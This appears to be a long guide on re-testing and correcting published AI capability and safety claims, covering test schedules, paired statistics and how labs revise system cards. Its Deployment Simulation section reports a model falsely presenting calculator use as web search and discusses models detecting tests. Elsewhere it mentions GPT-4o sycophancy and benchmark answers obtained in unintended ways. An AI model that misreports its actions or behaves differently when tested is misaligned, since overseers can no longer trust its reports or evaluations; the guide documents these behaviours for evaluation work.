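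- The company corrects the claim or repairs the system immediately after the test. Any delay adds to the stale time.
- Every test finds all the damage.

The last assumption matters most for quick tests. Safety engineers use the same kind of average for hidden faults in protective equipment. To calculate it, Lundteigen and Rausand assume in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the equipment is as good as new after each test. For tests that examine only some components, *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, tracks the untested part separately.

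The same approach works for a capability claim. Suppose there is one damaging change every two months, a monthly regression set catches 70% of such changes, and a full re-test every six months catches the rest. The claim is stale about 44% of the time, compared with 21% if the monthly set caught every change. Adding the monthly set is considerably better than running six-monthly tests alone, but it doesn't replace more frequent full tests.

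### Estimating the rate of damaging changes

Srivastava and Sah suggest that evidence about an AI system might last for years for a simple classifier in a stable setting, but only weeks for an AI agent in a changing market. They argue that the interval between tests should depend on the measured rate of decay rather than on a habit such as an annual review. Their decay curve is only an illustration, and they acknowledge that real evidence often loses its value suddenly.

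The hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the rate of suspected changes differs between providers. The average was 0.86 per endpoint per year, but Fireworks AI had 2.2 and Lambda 1.9. Their later daily checks imply about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the earlier average, probably because the methods and the selection of endpoints differed.

Neither average estimates r directly, because the monitors could not distinguish damaging changes from harmless ones and did not cover the deployer's own changes.

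A company can estimate r, the monthly rate of damaging changes, from its own tests, but counting stale results gives too low a rate because two damaging changes between tests are counted as one. If tests are T months apart, the chance that a test finds a stale claim is 1 − e^(−rT). If half of a company's six-monthly tests find one, then e^(−6r) is 0.5 and r is about 0.116, or one damaging change every 8.7 months. A simple count would give one every 12 months.

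If triggers catch three-quarters of the damaging changes and the company deals with them at once, scheduled tests only have to find the remaining quarter. In the example with one damaging change every two months, this lowers the stale share from 68% to 30% with tests every six months. Improving the change log may therefore be cheaper than testing more often.

### Weighing the cost of tests against the harm

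Let c be the cost of one test and h the harm that a stale claim causes per month. The average monthly cost of a schedule is c/T for the tests plus h times the stale share. When damaging changes are rare compared with tests, the stale share is about rT/2. The total cost is then lowest at about

**T = √(2c / (hr))**

If the harm is four times as large, the company should test twice as often.

Consider two invented systems. The shop's refund assistant costs $300 to test, and a stale claim costs the shop $400 a month in wrong answers and complaints. A bank's agent pays suppliers' invoices. It costs $20,000 to test, and a stale error rate costs the bank $300,000 a month because it has planned too few human checks. Triggers miss one damaging change a year at the shop and two a year at the bank. With the full formula for the stale share, the average monthly costs are:

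| Interval between full tests | Shop's assistant | Bank's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | $608 | $52,200 |
| 1 month | $316 | $43,700 |
| 3 months | $146 | $70,600 |
| 6 months | $135 | $113,700 |
| 12 months | $172 | $172,000 |

The shop's costs are similar for any interval between three months and a year, so it has little to gain from finding the best one. The bank would pay more than twice as much with tests every six months, the interval in the EU Code, as with monthly tests. All these inputs are guesses, so a company should try several values before settling on a schedule.

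Some harms, such as injuries, should not be given a monetary value in the calculation, so Srivastava keeps them separate from financial losses. A company can instead choose the largest share of time it would accept having a stale result and set the test interval from that. With one damaging change every six months, a limit of 5% requires a test about every 18 days.

The stale share also doesn't show how many people encounter a fault before a test finds it. HSE advises testing protective equipment much more often than anyone is likely to need it. A chatbot that answers thousands of questions a day can't meet this standard, because users will probably encounter a new fault before the next scheduled test. Scheduled tests limit how long a fault lasts, but to keep it from reaching users at all, the company has to test changes before release.

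### Two illustrative schedules

These schedules combine the triggers with a calendar. The intervals and limits are illustrations, not recommendations for every shop or bank.

| | Low stakes: shop's refund assistant | High stakes: bank's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check for changes | Daily | Hourly |
| Quick regression set | After small changes, and every month | Before every release, and every week |
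| Full re-test | After large changes, and every 3 months | Before releasing large changes, and every month |
| Renewed search for new abilities | After a new model or tool, and every year | Before releasing a new model or tool, and every 3 months |
| Largest accepted loss since the last version | 2 points | 1 point |
| Largest accepted loss since the published figure | 3 points | 1 point |
| If a test is overdue | Remove the figure from the website | An employee approves every payment |

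The shop tests every three months because customers' questions change with the season, although testing every six months would be slightly cheaper. Automatic checks can run often, even for low-stakes systems. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running their later method every hour would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

Srivastava's default intervals cover a similar range. For the highest-priority risks, the defaults are daily checks of warning signs, weekly human review, monthly re-tests of safeguards, and a 90-day limit on permission to use the system. For the lowest-priority risks, re-tests are annual. Srivastava also calls these values illustrative.

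A company should judge the stakes by what could happen if its safeguards failed. The bank's agent is still a high-stakes system even if a filter usually stops wrong payments, because the filter may be the part that has changed. A "cannot do" claim that justifies leaving out a safeguard also belongs on the stricter schedule, even if the product seems harmless.

If a company can't run all the tests on its schedule, giving the most tests to the claims that change fastest can be a mistake. Suppose it can run 12 tests a year for two equally important claims, one that becomes outdated once a year and another that becomes outdated twice a month. Under Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula, six tests for each keep the claims current 58% of the time on average. Dividing the tests in proportion to the rates of change lowers this to 42%, because the second claim changes too often for even monthly tests to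 keep it current. The company would do better to withdraw that claim or replace it with one that its tests can support.

Srivastava suggests paying for checks in order of priority, breaking ties first by the severity of the possible harm, and reserving some money for random audits. The company should give the people who oversee the system a list of the checks it can't afford, instead of moving those risks to a less demanding schedule.

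## Running the re-test and telling a real change from noise

Suppose the provider of the online shop's model releases a new snapshot in December. The shop asks it the same 500 refund questions as before, and the number of right answers falls from 410 to 400. The new snapshot may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance. To find out, the shop has to keep everything else the same and work out how much the score varies by chance.

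### Setting up a fair comparison

The shop has to keep its old configuration working until the test is over. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the old configuration. The shop keeps calling the old snapshot and saves copies of the system prompt, tools and policy documents in its claim record.
2. Change one part, such as the snapshot, and leave the rest alone.
3. Ask both versions the same questions in the same week, alternating between them. If the provider changes a filter or its serving software that week, which the shop can't prevent, the change will affect both versions about equally.
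4. Ask each question several times, because answers vary from run to run.
5. Add fresh questions that cannot have been in either model's training data.
6. If the new version does worse, adapt the prompt to it and test again before concluding that it has lost an ability.

If the provider has retired the old snapshot, the shop can still use the answers it saved in November, though it can't rule out other changes since then.

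Testing one change at a time shows what each change does, but not how changes work together. In this invented example, the shop tries a new model and a new prompt:

| | Old prompt | Prompt adapted to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 82% | 79% |
| New model | 80% | 87% |

Each change makes the assistant worse on its own, but together they improve it by five points. The reverse happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, when changes that had each looked beneficial made the model sycophantic when combined. The shop should therefore also test the final combination. With five changed parts, that takes seven runs (the old configuration, five single changes and the final combination), while testing every combination would take 32.

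Adapting the prompt matters most for "cannot do" claims. A prompt written for one model may contain workarounds that confuse the next one. The shop should adapt it on separate practice questions, because tuning it on the test questions would inflate the score. It should also put similar effort into the old model's prompt. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a prompt change that helps with 90% of cases may cause failures in the other 10%, so the shop should run the full test on the adapted prompt too.

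Even 50 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%, because a system that succeeds 5.8% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 50 attempts ((1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tester would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%.

### Comparing the answers question by question

Because both versions answered the same questions, the shop can sort the results into four groups:

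| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The new version lost 30 questions and gained 20. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 50 questions would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates how often 50 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20, in either direction:

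p = 2 × P(at least 30 heads in 50 tosses) ≈ 0.20

A difference this large would therefore occur about one time in five even if nothing had changed. With 25 or more such questions, testers often use an approximation instead, as in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Here the approximate test statistic is (|30 − 20| − 1)² / 50 = 1.62, which also gives a p-value of about 0.20.

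The p-value doesn't show how large the loss might be. For that, the shop needs a confidence interval. With b losses, c gains and n questions, the 95% interval for the change is

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives −2.0 ± 2.8 points, a range of about −4.8 to +0.8. If the shop had ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of questions, the range would have been −6.9 to +2.9.

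The result therefore establishes neither that the assistant got worse nor that it still performs as published. If the shop tolerates a loss of at most 3 points, it needs an interval that lies entirely above −3, but this one extends to −4.8. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of reducing bias in grading models, recommends reading such a result as "no evidence of effect at n=400" (its own sample size), not as "no effect". A company that keeps a claim whenever the drop is not statistically significant has an incentive to run small tests, because they rarely produce significant results.

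### Answers that were right before

The 30 lost questions are negative flips, meaning that the old version answered them correctly and the new one answers them incorrectly (Sheng and Lu, 2026, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*). The negative flip rate is their share of the questions the old version got right, here 30/410, or 7.3%. The shop should read all 30. If they are scattered over many topics, they may be noise. If 25 of them concern damaged goods, customers with damaged goods have a problem that the total score doesn't show.

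Updates cause negative flips even when they clearly improve a model. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, each new model failed 10 to 17 tasks that the old one had solved. On a general knowledge test, one old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while its successor chose the howler monkey.

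Re-testing only the questions most likely to flip would save money, but Sheng and Lu found no reliable way to predict them. On multiple-choice questions, the old model had usually been less confident about the answers that later flipped. On HumanEval, its confidence predicted flips little better than guessing, and for two updates it was worse than guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right.

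Even when the total score barely changes, an updated model may fail items that the old one passed. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to language models, found more of these "negative flips" when the overall improvement was small.

### How many questions a test needs

For a paired test with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is approximately

**N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ² ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²**

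where d is the share of questions on which exactly one version is right and δ is the change the tester wants to detect. The shop's versions disagree on 50 of 500 questions, so d is 0.10. To detect a 2-point drop, it needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,960 questions.

If each version answers its own set of questions, the number per version is

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²**

With p₁ = 0.82 and p₂ = 0.80, this comes to about 6,000.

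| Drop from 82% to detect | Paired questions | Unpaired questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 23,700 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 6,040 |
| 4 points | 490 | 1,570 |

With 500 questions, the shop can therefore reliably detect a drop of about 4 points, but it wanted to tolerate no more than 3. To show that the loss is below 3 points, it would need about 870 questions if the new version is as good as the old one. If the true loss is 1 point, it would need about 1,960, because the test then has to distinguish a loss of 1 point from a loss of 3, a gap of only 2 points.

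Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both versions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many questions paired and unpaired tests would need for 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard. The unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect, with 80% power, a gap of the size observed.

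Kotawala also warns about a mistake that halves the sample size. Many calculators handle only unpaired tests, so users may multiply the result by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' answers. In Kotawala's example, the models score 65% and 60%, and ρ is 0.30. Three of the five formulas and tools give 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515. The correct number is 1,028, because both models' scores vary and the shortcut doesn't account for this.

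All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. If 40 of the shop's questions concern the same clause in its refund policy, one misreading could make all 40 answers wrong, so the set contains less information than the same number of independent questions would. Kotawala found that another leaderboard had too few questions to tell apart the models in four of nine neighbouring pairs. The number rose to six when the calculation allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

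### Repeated runs

A score varies for two reasons, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another 500 might have been easier. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. If each version answers every question K times, the variance of the measured change is

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

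Repeating the questions therefore reduces only the second part. Suppose prediction noise accounts for 0.06 of the shop's variance of 0.10. With four runs per question, the variance falls to 0.04 + 0.06/4 = 0.055, and the shop needs about 1,080 questions instead of 1,960 to detect a 2-point drop. But it has to collect more than twice as many answers from each version. Repeats are worthwhile when writing and checking questions costs more than running the model. The shop should average the results for each question before comparing versions, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

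Wang found that prediction noise usually makes up most of the noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, an unpaired comparison of two models that solve about half the tasks typically needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Repeating the test also shows which individual answers have really changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked old and new versions of two small models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised the average score by only 1.6 points, but the new version did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, with the losses concentrated in physics.

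Cacioli then checked what a single run of each Llama version would have shown. It would have missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it showed would have been noise. About three runs per question would have been enough for reliable results. A question that a model always gets right can only get worse, which explains some of the movement. For Qwen, the other model, no more questions got worse than chance could produce.

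### Testing many claims at once

A company that re-tests 20 published claims will probably get at least one false alarm, even if none of the claims has become outdated. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is usually lower if the tests share questions, because their errors then tend to occur together.

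The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 claims needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but the shop would need about 3,730 paired questions instead of 1,960 to detect a 2-point drop with the same power.

The company could also repeat every significant test on fresh questions and act only if the second result is significant too. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 claims then falls to about 5%. However, if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, the chance that both detect it is only 64%. For a claim about safety, the company may prefer to investigate after the first significant result and accept some wasted work.

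### When the test itself has changed

A new grader can change a score even when the answers stay the same, as with DRACO. Suppose the provider retires the model that grades the shop's answers, and its replacement gives the new version 400 out of 500. Before comparing this with the old version's 410, the shop should have the new grader mark the old version's saved answers. If it accepts only 396 of them, the new version is four answers ahead under the same grader.

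Leaked questions usually raise scores. A new version trained on them may do better on the old test without being more useful to customers. If the new version leads by 5 points on the old questions but has no lead on fresh ones, the shop has reason to suspect a leak. December's questions may be harder than October's, but the comparison is still fair if both versions answer them.

Fresh questions also measure something different from old ones. A February 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, ExecutiveGov reports. The shop's customers care about accuracy on the wider population. In July, NIST started an evaluation program that hides test data from developers to prevent leaks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

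### Five months of ratings for an interviewing agent

Human reviewers can distort a comparison as much as a new grading model can. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, an October working paper, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches. They used a nine-category checklist that included conversation structure, delays, audio quality and frozen video, and flagged critical failures such as a dropped session.

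One reviewer, A, scored part of every batch. A second, B, joined on May 21 and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. A third scored part of one batch. Because A and B worked on the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' strictness from changes in the agent. They treated each score as the sum of the agent's quality in that batch, the reviewer's strictness and random variation.

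Reviewer B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's for the same batches. The date of an interview explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while date and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The two reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen and disagreed most about delays, where they had to judge when a pause was too long. However, B flagged fewer critical failures than A.

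The raw scores showed almost no trend over the five months, but the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations. B scored 43% of the interviews in the August 10 batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations, and hid most of the improvement since early May. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also rose.

The overall score also didn't show that the rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Five of the nine categories improved significantly when tested separately, but only the improvement in conversation structure remained significant after a strict correction for testing nine categories.

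Zhang and Esposito then compared the scores with the company's change log, which listed three releases that affected the agent's behaviour, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the April release. The company may have changed something that it didn't log, the vendor may have updated a model under the same name, or the mix of job applicants may have changed. The data aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

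Zhang and Esposito used such movements to estimate how fast an evaluation loses its value. They estimated that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the company could no longer have told whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around the April release, the largest change they measured at any release. The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks, partly because the estimate rests mainly on a single jump. The estimate covers only one agent, so it does not establish a general interval for re-testing.

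Support tickets give some independent evidence that the agent improved. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But the mix of applicants changed during the study, and nobody knows whether the new applicants were equally likely to complain. Both reviewers could also have become more lenient over time, and the adjustment would not reveal this. Because the company evaluated the agent throughout, the study can't show that evaluation caused the improvement.

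Still, the gap between the reviewers is large and appeared in all nine batches they shared. A company that changes reviewers should have the old and new ones score some of the same answers before comparing results. For the same reason, Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of a grading model as a separate reviewer.

A checklist can also miss a problem that reviewers notice. When the company tested a version with experimental changes, the average overall impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist scores barely moved. The company never released that version to applicants.

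### Replaying past conversations

Test questions, even fresh ones, may not resemble what users actually ask. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation instead replays real conversations with a new model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
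2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use fixed grading instructions to count each known kind of misbehaviour, and treat the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

In the last step, OpenAI again measures a published rate, this time under real conditions and with the same graders. Few other safety tests include this check.

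OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 16, 2026) describes a test of the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model's release. Forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The paper reports that half of all forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast between about 7 and 15.

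The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, was right in 7.

However, for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Many rates had hardly changed. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

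The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and falsely presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replay should have reproduced the real rates but did not, mainly because it ran the model differently from the live product. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

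Deployers can use the same check. Before the shop trusts a simulated result for a new model, it can replay old conversations with its current model and see whether the error rate matches the one its customers experience. If the rates differ, the shop should correct the simulation first.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave unusually well. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

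Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a replay could delete files or send messages. So OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. It gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The shop would need a similar arrangement so that replaying October's chats doesn't issue the refunds again.

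Deployment Simulation is least useful for rare failures and new abilities. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do, so they are a poor test of "cannot do" claims. Each simulation covers only the model's next reply, not the user's response to it. The trial excluded conversations with file attachments and all use through the API, so its error rates may not apply to other companies' products.

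For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use in ChatGPT than it did from one model to the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain part of this. Comparing the week before an update with the week after it could therefore be misleading.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 64% of the time. That is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to show on its own that a published safety rate is outdated.

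## Correcting published claims and informing the people who rely on them

A re-test helps people only after the company updates what it tells them. The online shop states on its website that its assistant answered 82% of refund questions correctly in a November 2026 test. Once a re-test is finished or overdue, the shop can confirm that statement with a new date, narrow it, replace it, mark it as untested for the current version, or withdraw it.

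### Five kinds of correction

The results in these examples are invented.

| Correction | When it is right | What the shop could write |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | A full re-test rules out a loss larger than the shop accepts | "In tests in November 2026 and February 2027, our assistant answered about 82% of refund questions correctly." |
| Narrow | The claim still holds for some topics, users or settings | "In a February 2027 test, our assistant answered 85% of refund questions correctly, excluding damaged goods, which our staff now handle." |
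| Replace | A full re-test gives a different figure | "In a February 2027 test, our assistant answered 76% of refund questions correctly, down from 82% in November 2026." |
| Mark as untested | The system has changed and the re-test isn't finished | "Our assistant answered 82% of refund questions correctly in November 2026, but we have not yet tested its new model." |
| Withdraw | The original test was faulty, or the shop can't test often enough to support any figure | "We have withdrawn our 82% figure because our answer key contained errors." |

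The shop can't confirm its claim from the December comparison, in which the new snapshot got 400 of 500 questions right, because the true loss could be as large as 4.8 points. But it doesn't have to prove a decline before replacing the figure. It can publish the best estimate for the system customers now use, which is 80%, plus or minus 3.5 points.

The shop should publish the new score after every full re-test, whether it rises or falls. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy stays at 82%, and the shop tests it four times a year with 500 new questions each time but publishes only the best result. Each score has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and the highest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard errors above the true value. The shop would typically advertise almost 84%, even though each test was fair.

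Narrowing a claim carries a similar risk. If the shop drops questions about damaged goods from the test because the assistant did badly on them, the remaining score will look better partly by luck. The shop should test the narrower claim on new questions. It also has to send questions about damaged goods to its staff, or customers will keep getting wrong answers that the published score doesn't reflect.

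Marking a claim as untested takes a minute, so the shop can do it on the day it changes the model. The mark is temporary, and the schedule suggested earlier has the shop remove the figure once a test is overdue. OpenAI (2026) uses a related label for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with more computation running in parallel. It says it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could matter.

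"Cannot do" claims need a stricter rule. If the shop states that its assistant cannot issue a refund without an employee's approval, one confirmed refund without approval is enough reason to withdraw the claim. The shop may also have relied on the claim when it decided not to set a spending limit, in which case the correction is complete only when the limit is in place.

In the first three weeks after launch, OpenAI made several of these corrections to the GPT-6 Astra card. On September 9 it narrowed its alignment claims by adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and it withdrew a chart that could confuse readers. On September 22 it replaced Astra's HealthBench scores. For some alignment tests that it had since revised, it added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This last method best helps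 readers tell whether the model or the test has changed.

### From a single hub to dated documents

OpenAI first tried to keep its safety results current on a single page, the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). It launched the hub in May 2025 because system cards describe a model only at launch. Visitors could select a test and compare OpenAI's models on it. The tests covered forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model follows the developer's instructions when they conflict with a user's. OpenAI promised periodic updates and said it would change the tests as older ones stopped showing differences between models.

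The hub included only some of OpenAI's safety tests, all of them on text. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that OpenAI both ran the tests and chose which results to share, so outsiders had no guarantee of learning about every problem.

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub (*Deployment safety*) lists system cards, addenda and updates as separate documents, a few with a date in the title. A new document doesn't have to overwrite an old one, so a reader can still see what OpenAI claimed in July after it publishes different figures in September.

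The labels inside the documents have also become more precise. In the October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI called the two versions of GPT-5 Instant "gpt-5-aug-15" and "gpt-5-oct-3". It put an asterisk beside scores from tests that had not existed when it launched the August version. In a card published in August 2026, OpenAI distinguished the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT from the one in Codex by month. That card appeared on the day of the update, whereas users had been talking to the October version of GPT-5 Instant for 24 days before the addendum appeared.

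The drawback is that readers have to find all the relevant documents. Information about GPT-6 Luna is spread across an appendix to Astra's September 22 card, the October 7 card for Sol and Luna, and an October 29 addendum. Someone who finds only the appendix could easily mistake it for the current account. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded in September that OpenAI had moved system cards on its safety page behind a "Load more" button, so the cards were still available but took an extra step to reach. A short list of links to every later document, placed at the top of each model's card, would solve most of this problem.

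### Comparing scores from two cards

OpenAI warns in its cards that scores for older models may differ from those it published at launch. In July it wrote that these scores came from the latest versions of those models. In the data and training section of Astra's card, it says only that they "may reflect later versions". The health scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show why readers can't rely on either description alone.

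| Card | HealthBench Professional score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 60.5 | 3,228 characters |
| GPT-5.6 update, August | 54.0 | 2,894 characters |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 60.5 | 3,228 characters |

HealthBench Professional tests answers to questions from clinicians. The figures in Astra's card match those from July, including the average length, so OpenAI almost certainly reused the July result, although it had released a newer Sol in August. "Latest version" was ambiguous by then because ChatGPT and Codex were using different versions.

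Astra scored 64.7, which is 4.2 points above the July version and 10.7 above the August version. The larger gap may not show how much ChatGPT users gained. OpenAI ran the August card's safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, and if it did the same for HealthBench, part of the gap comes from that setting.

Test names can change too. OpenAI merged its "harassment" test into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore" in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and explained both changes in a note. Without the note, a reader could think that OpenAI had dropped the "violence" test, or could compare "hate" scores from an older and a newer card without realizing that they cover different sets of conversations.

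A change of method can make it impossible to check an earlier claim. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast how often that model would produce forbidden content in real use. By July it had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison between the forecasts and the real rates infeasible, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasts were accurate. OpenAI promised to make such checks possible in future cards.

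A reader comparing two models should use scores from the same table in the same card, and check the version and effort level for each. To find out how one model has changed, the reader needs results for every version on an unchanged test, as in OpenAI's August series for GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Whether old values stay visible

When OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, it gave the date and the reason, a misconfigured test, but showed only the new values in the card's table. A reader of the card alone can't tell how large the error was or whether the old scores were too high or too low. Vellum, an AI software company, had reported 63.4 for HealthBench Professional in its account of the launch, so the correction seems to have raised that score by 1.3 points and Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

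The record of changes to OpenAI's launch announcement was worse, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, had to reconstruct them from snapshots in an internet archive. In the first snapshot on September 3, Astra's rate of made-up facts was 4.2% and Sol's was 12.2%. About three hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening they had returned to their original values. While the lower figures were posted, Astra appeared to make up facts about a fifth as often as Sol, instead of about a third as often.

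OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the scores would be its best estimates for the models people can use. But one edit, which raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, used a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI said it was looking into reversing that edit. Some of the changes also favoured Anthropic's models, so they don't prove that OpenAI was choosing flattering runs. But without a log of changes, outsiders can't distinguish a correction from a rerun that happened to score higher. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what changed in a test when they revise its score.

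Anthropic often corrects its published claims. In the changelog for Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%. It gave both values and explained that a better detector had found three answers that the model had obtained in unintended ways. Anthropic counted those three as wrong without repeating the test, and rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up. For a team of agents, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran those questions again, and eight of the answers were still correct. The differences are tiny, but readers can see which figures Anthropic checked.

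Corrections to test conditions can matter even when the score stays the same. Anthropic first said that one test of Claude Opus 4.8 had a limit of one million tokens, then corrected this to no limit. Anyone who repeated the test under the original description could have got a lower score and wrongly suspected that the model had declined. Anthropic also admitted that it had misdescribed the training data for Claude Opus 4.5, which included the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 as well as the public training puzzles. The reported scores came from a separate set that the model had not trained on.

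Anthropic's logs are less helpful about changes to the system. On June 11, 2026, two days after the Fable 5 card appeared, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had changed the behavior of its safeguards for work on developing advanced language models. It rewrote the descriptions throughout the card to match. The log lists this change after entries about American spelling and minor formatting, so a deployer skimming it could miss the only item that affected its product.

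Anthropic sometimes gives larger updates a new version number. For example, it published an addendum to the Claude 4 card for Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4. A new number is clearer than a month label because a customer who sees "4.1" knows that scores for "4" may not apply.

Anthropic also publishes system prompts. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the company had started with the prompts for three models and promised to add later changes. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use other, unpublished versions. The log covers Claude's website and desktop and mobile apps, so the harmful instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April would not have belonged there.

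The change log for Astra's card has six entries, none of which records an edit to a system prompt. Yet OpenAI uses the system message for one of its safeguards, the instructions on when a model must ask for a user's approval, and lists the ability to update them quickly as an advantage. An edit could change the 3.0% rate of bad outcomes that OpenAI measured with those instructions.

Google, by contrast, gave its Antigravity agent a new version name when the agent's tools changed. DeepSeek's change log still shows many old scores, but it has no refusal scores for deepseek-chat. DeepSeek also releases its models' weights, so anyone who saved an earlier version can still run it after DeepSeek replaces it in its own service.

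### How a correction reaches users

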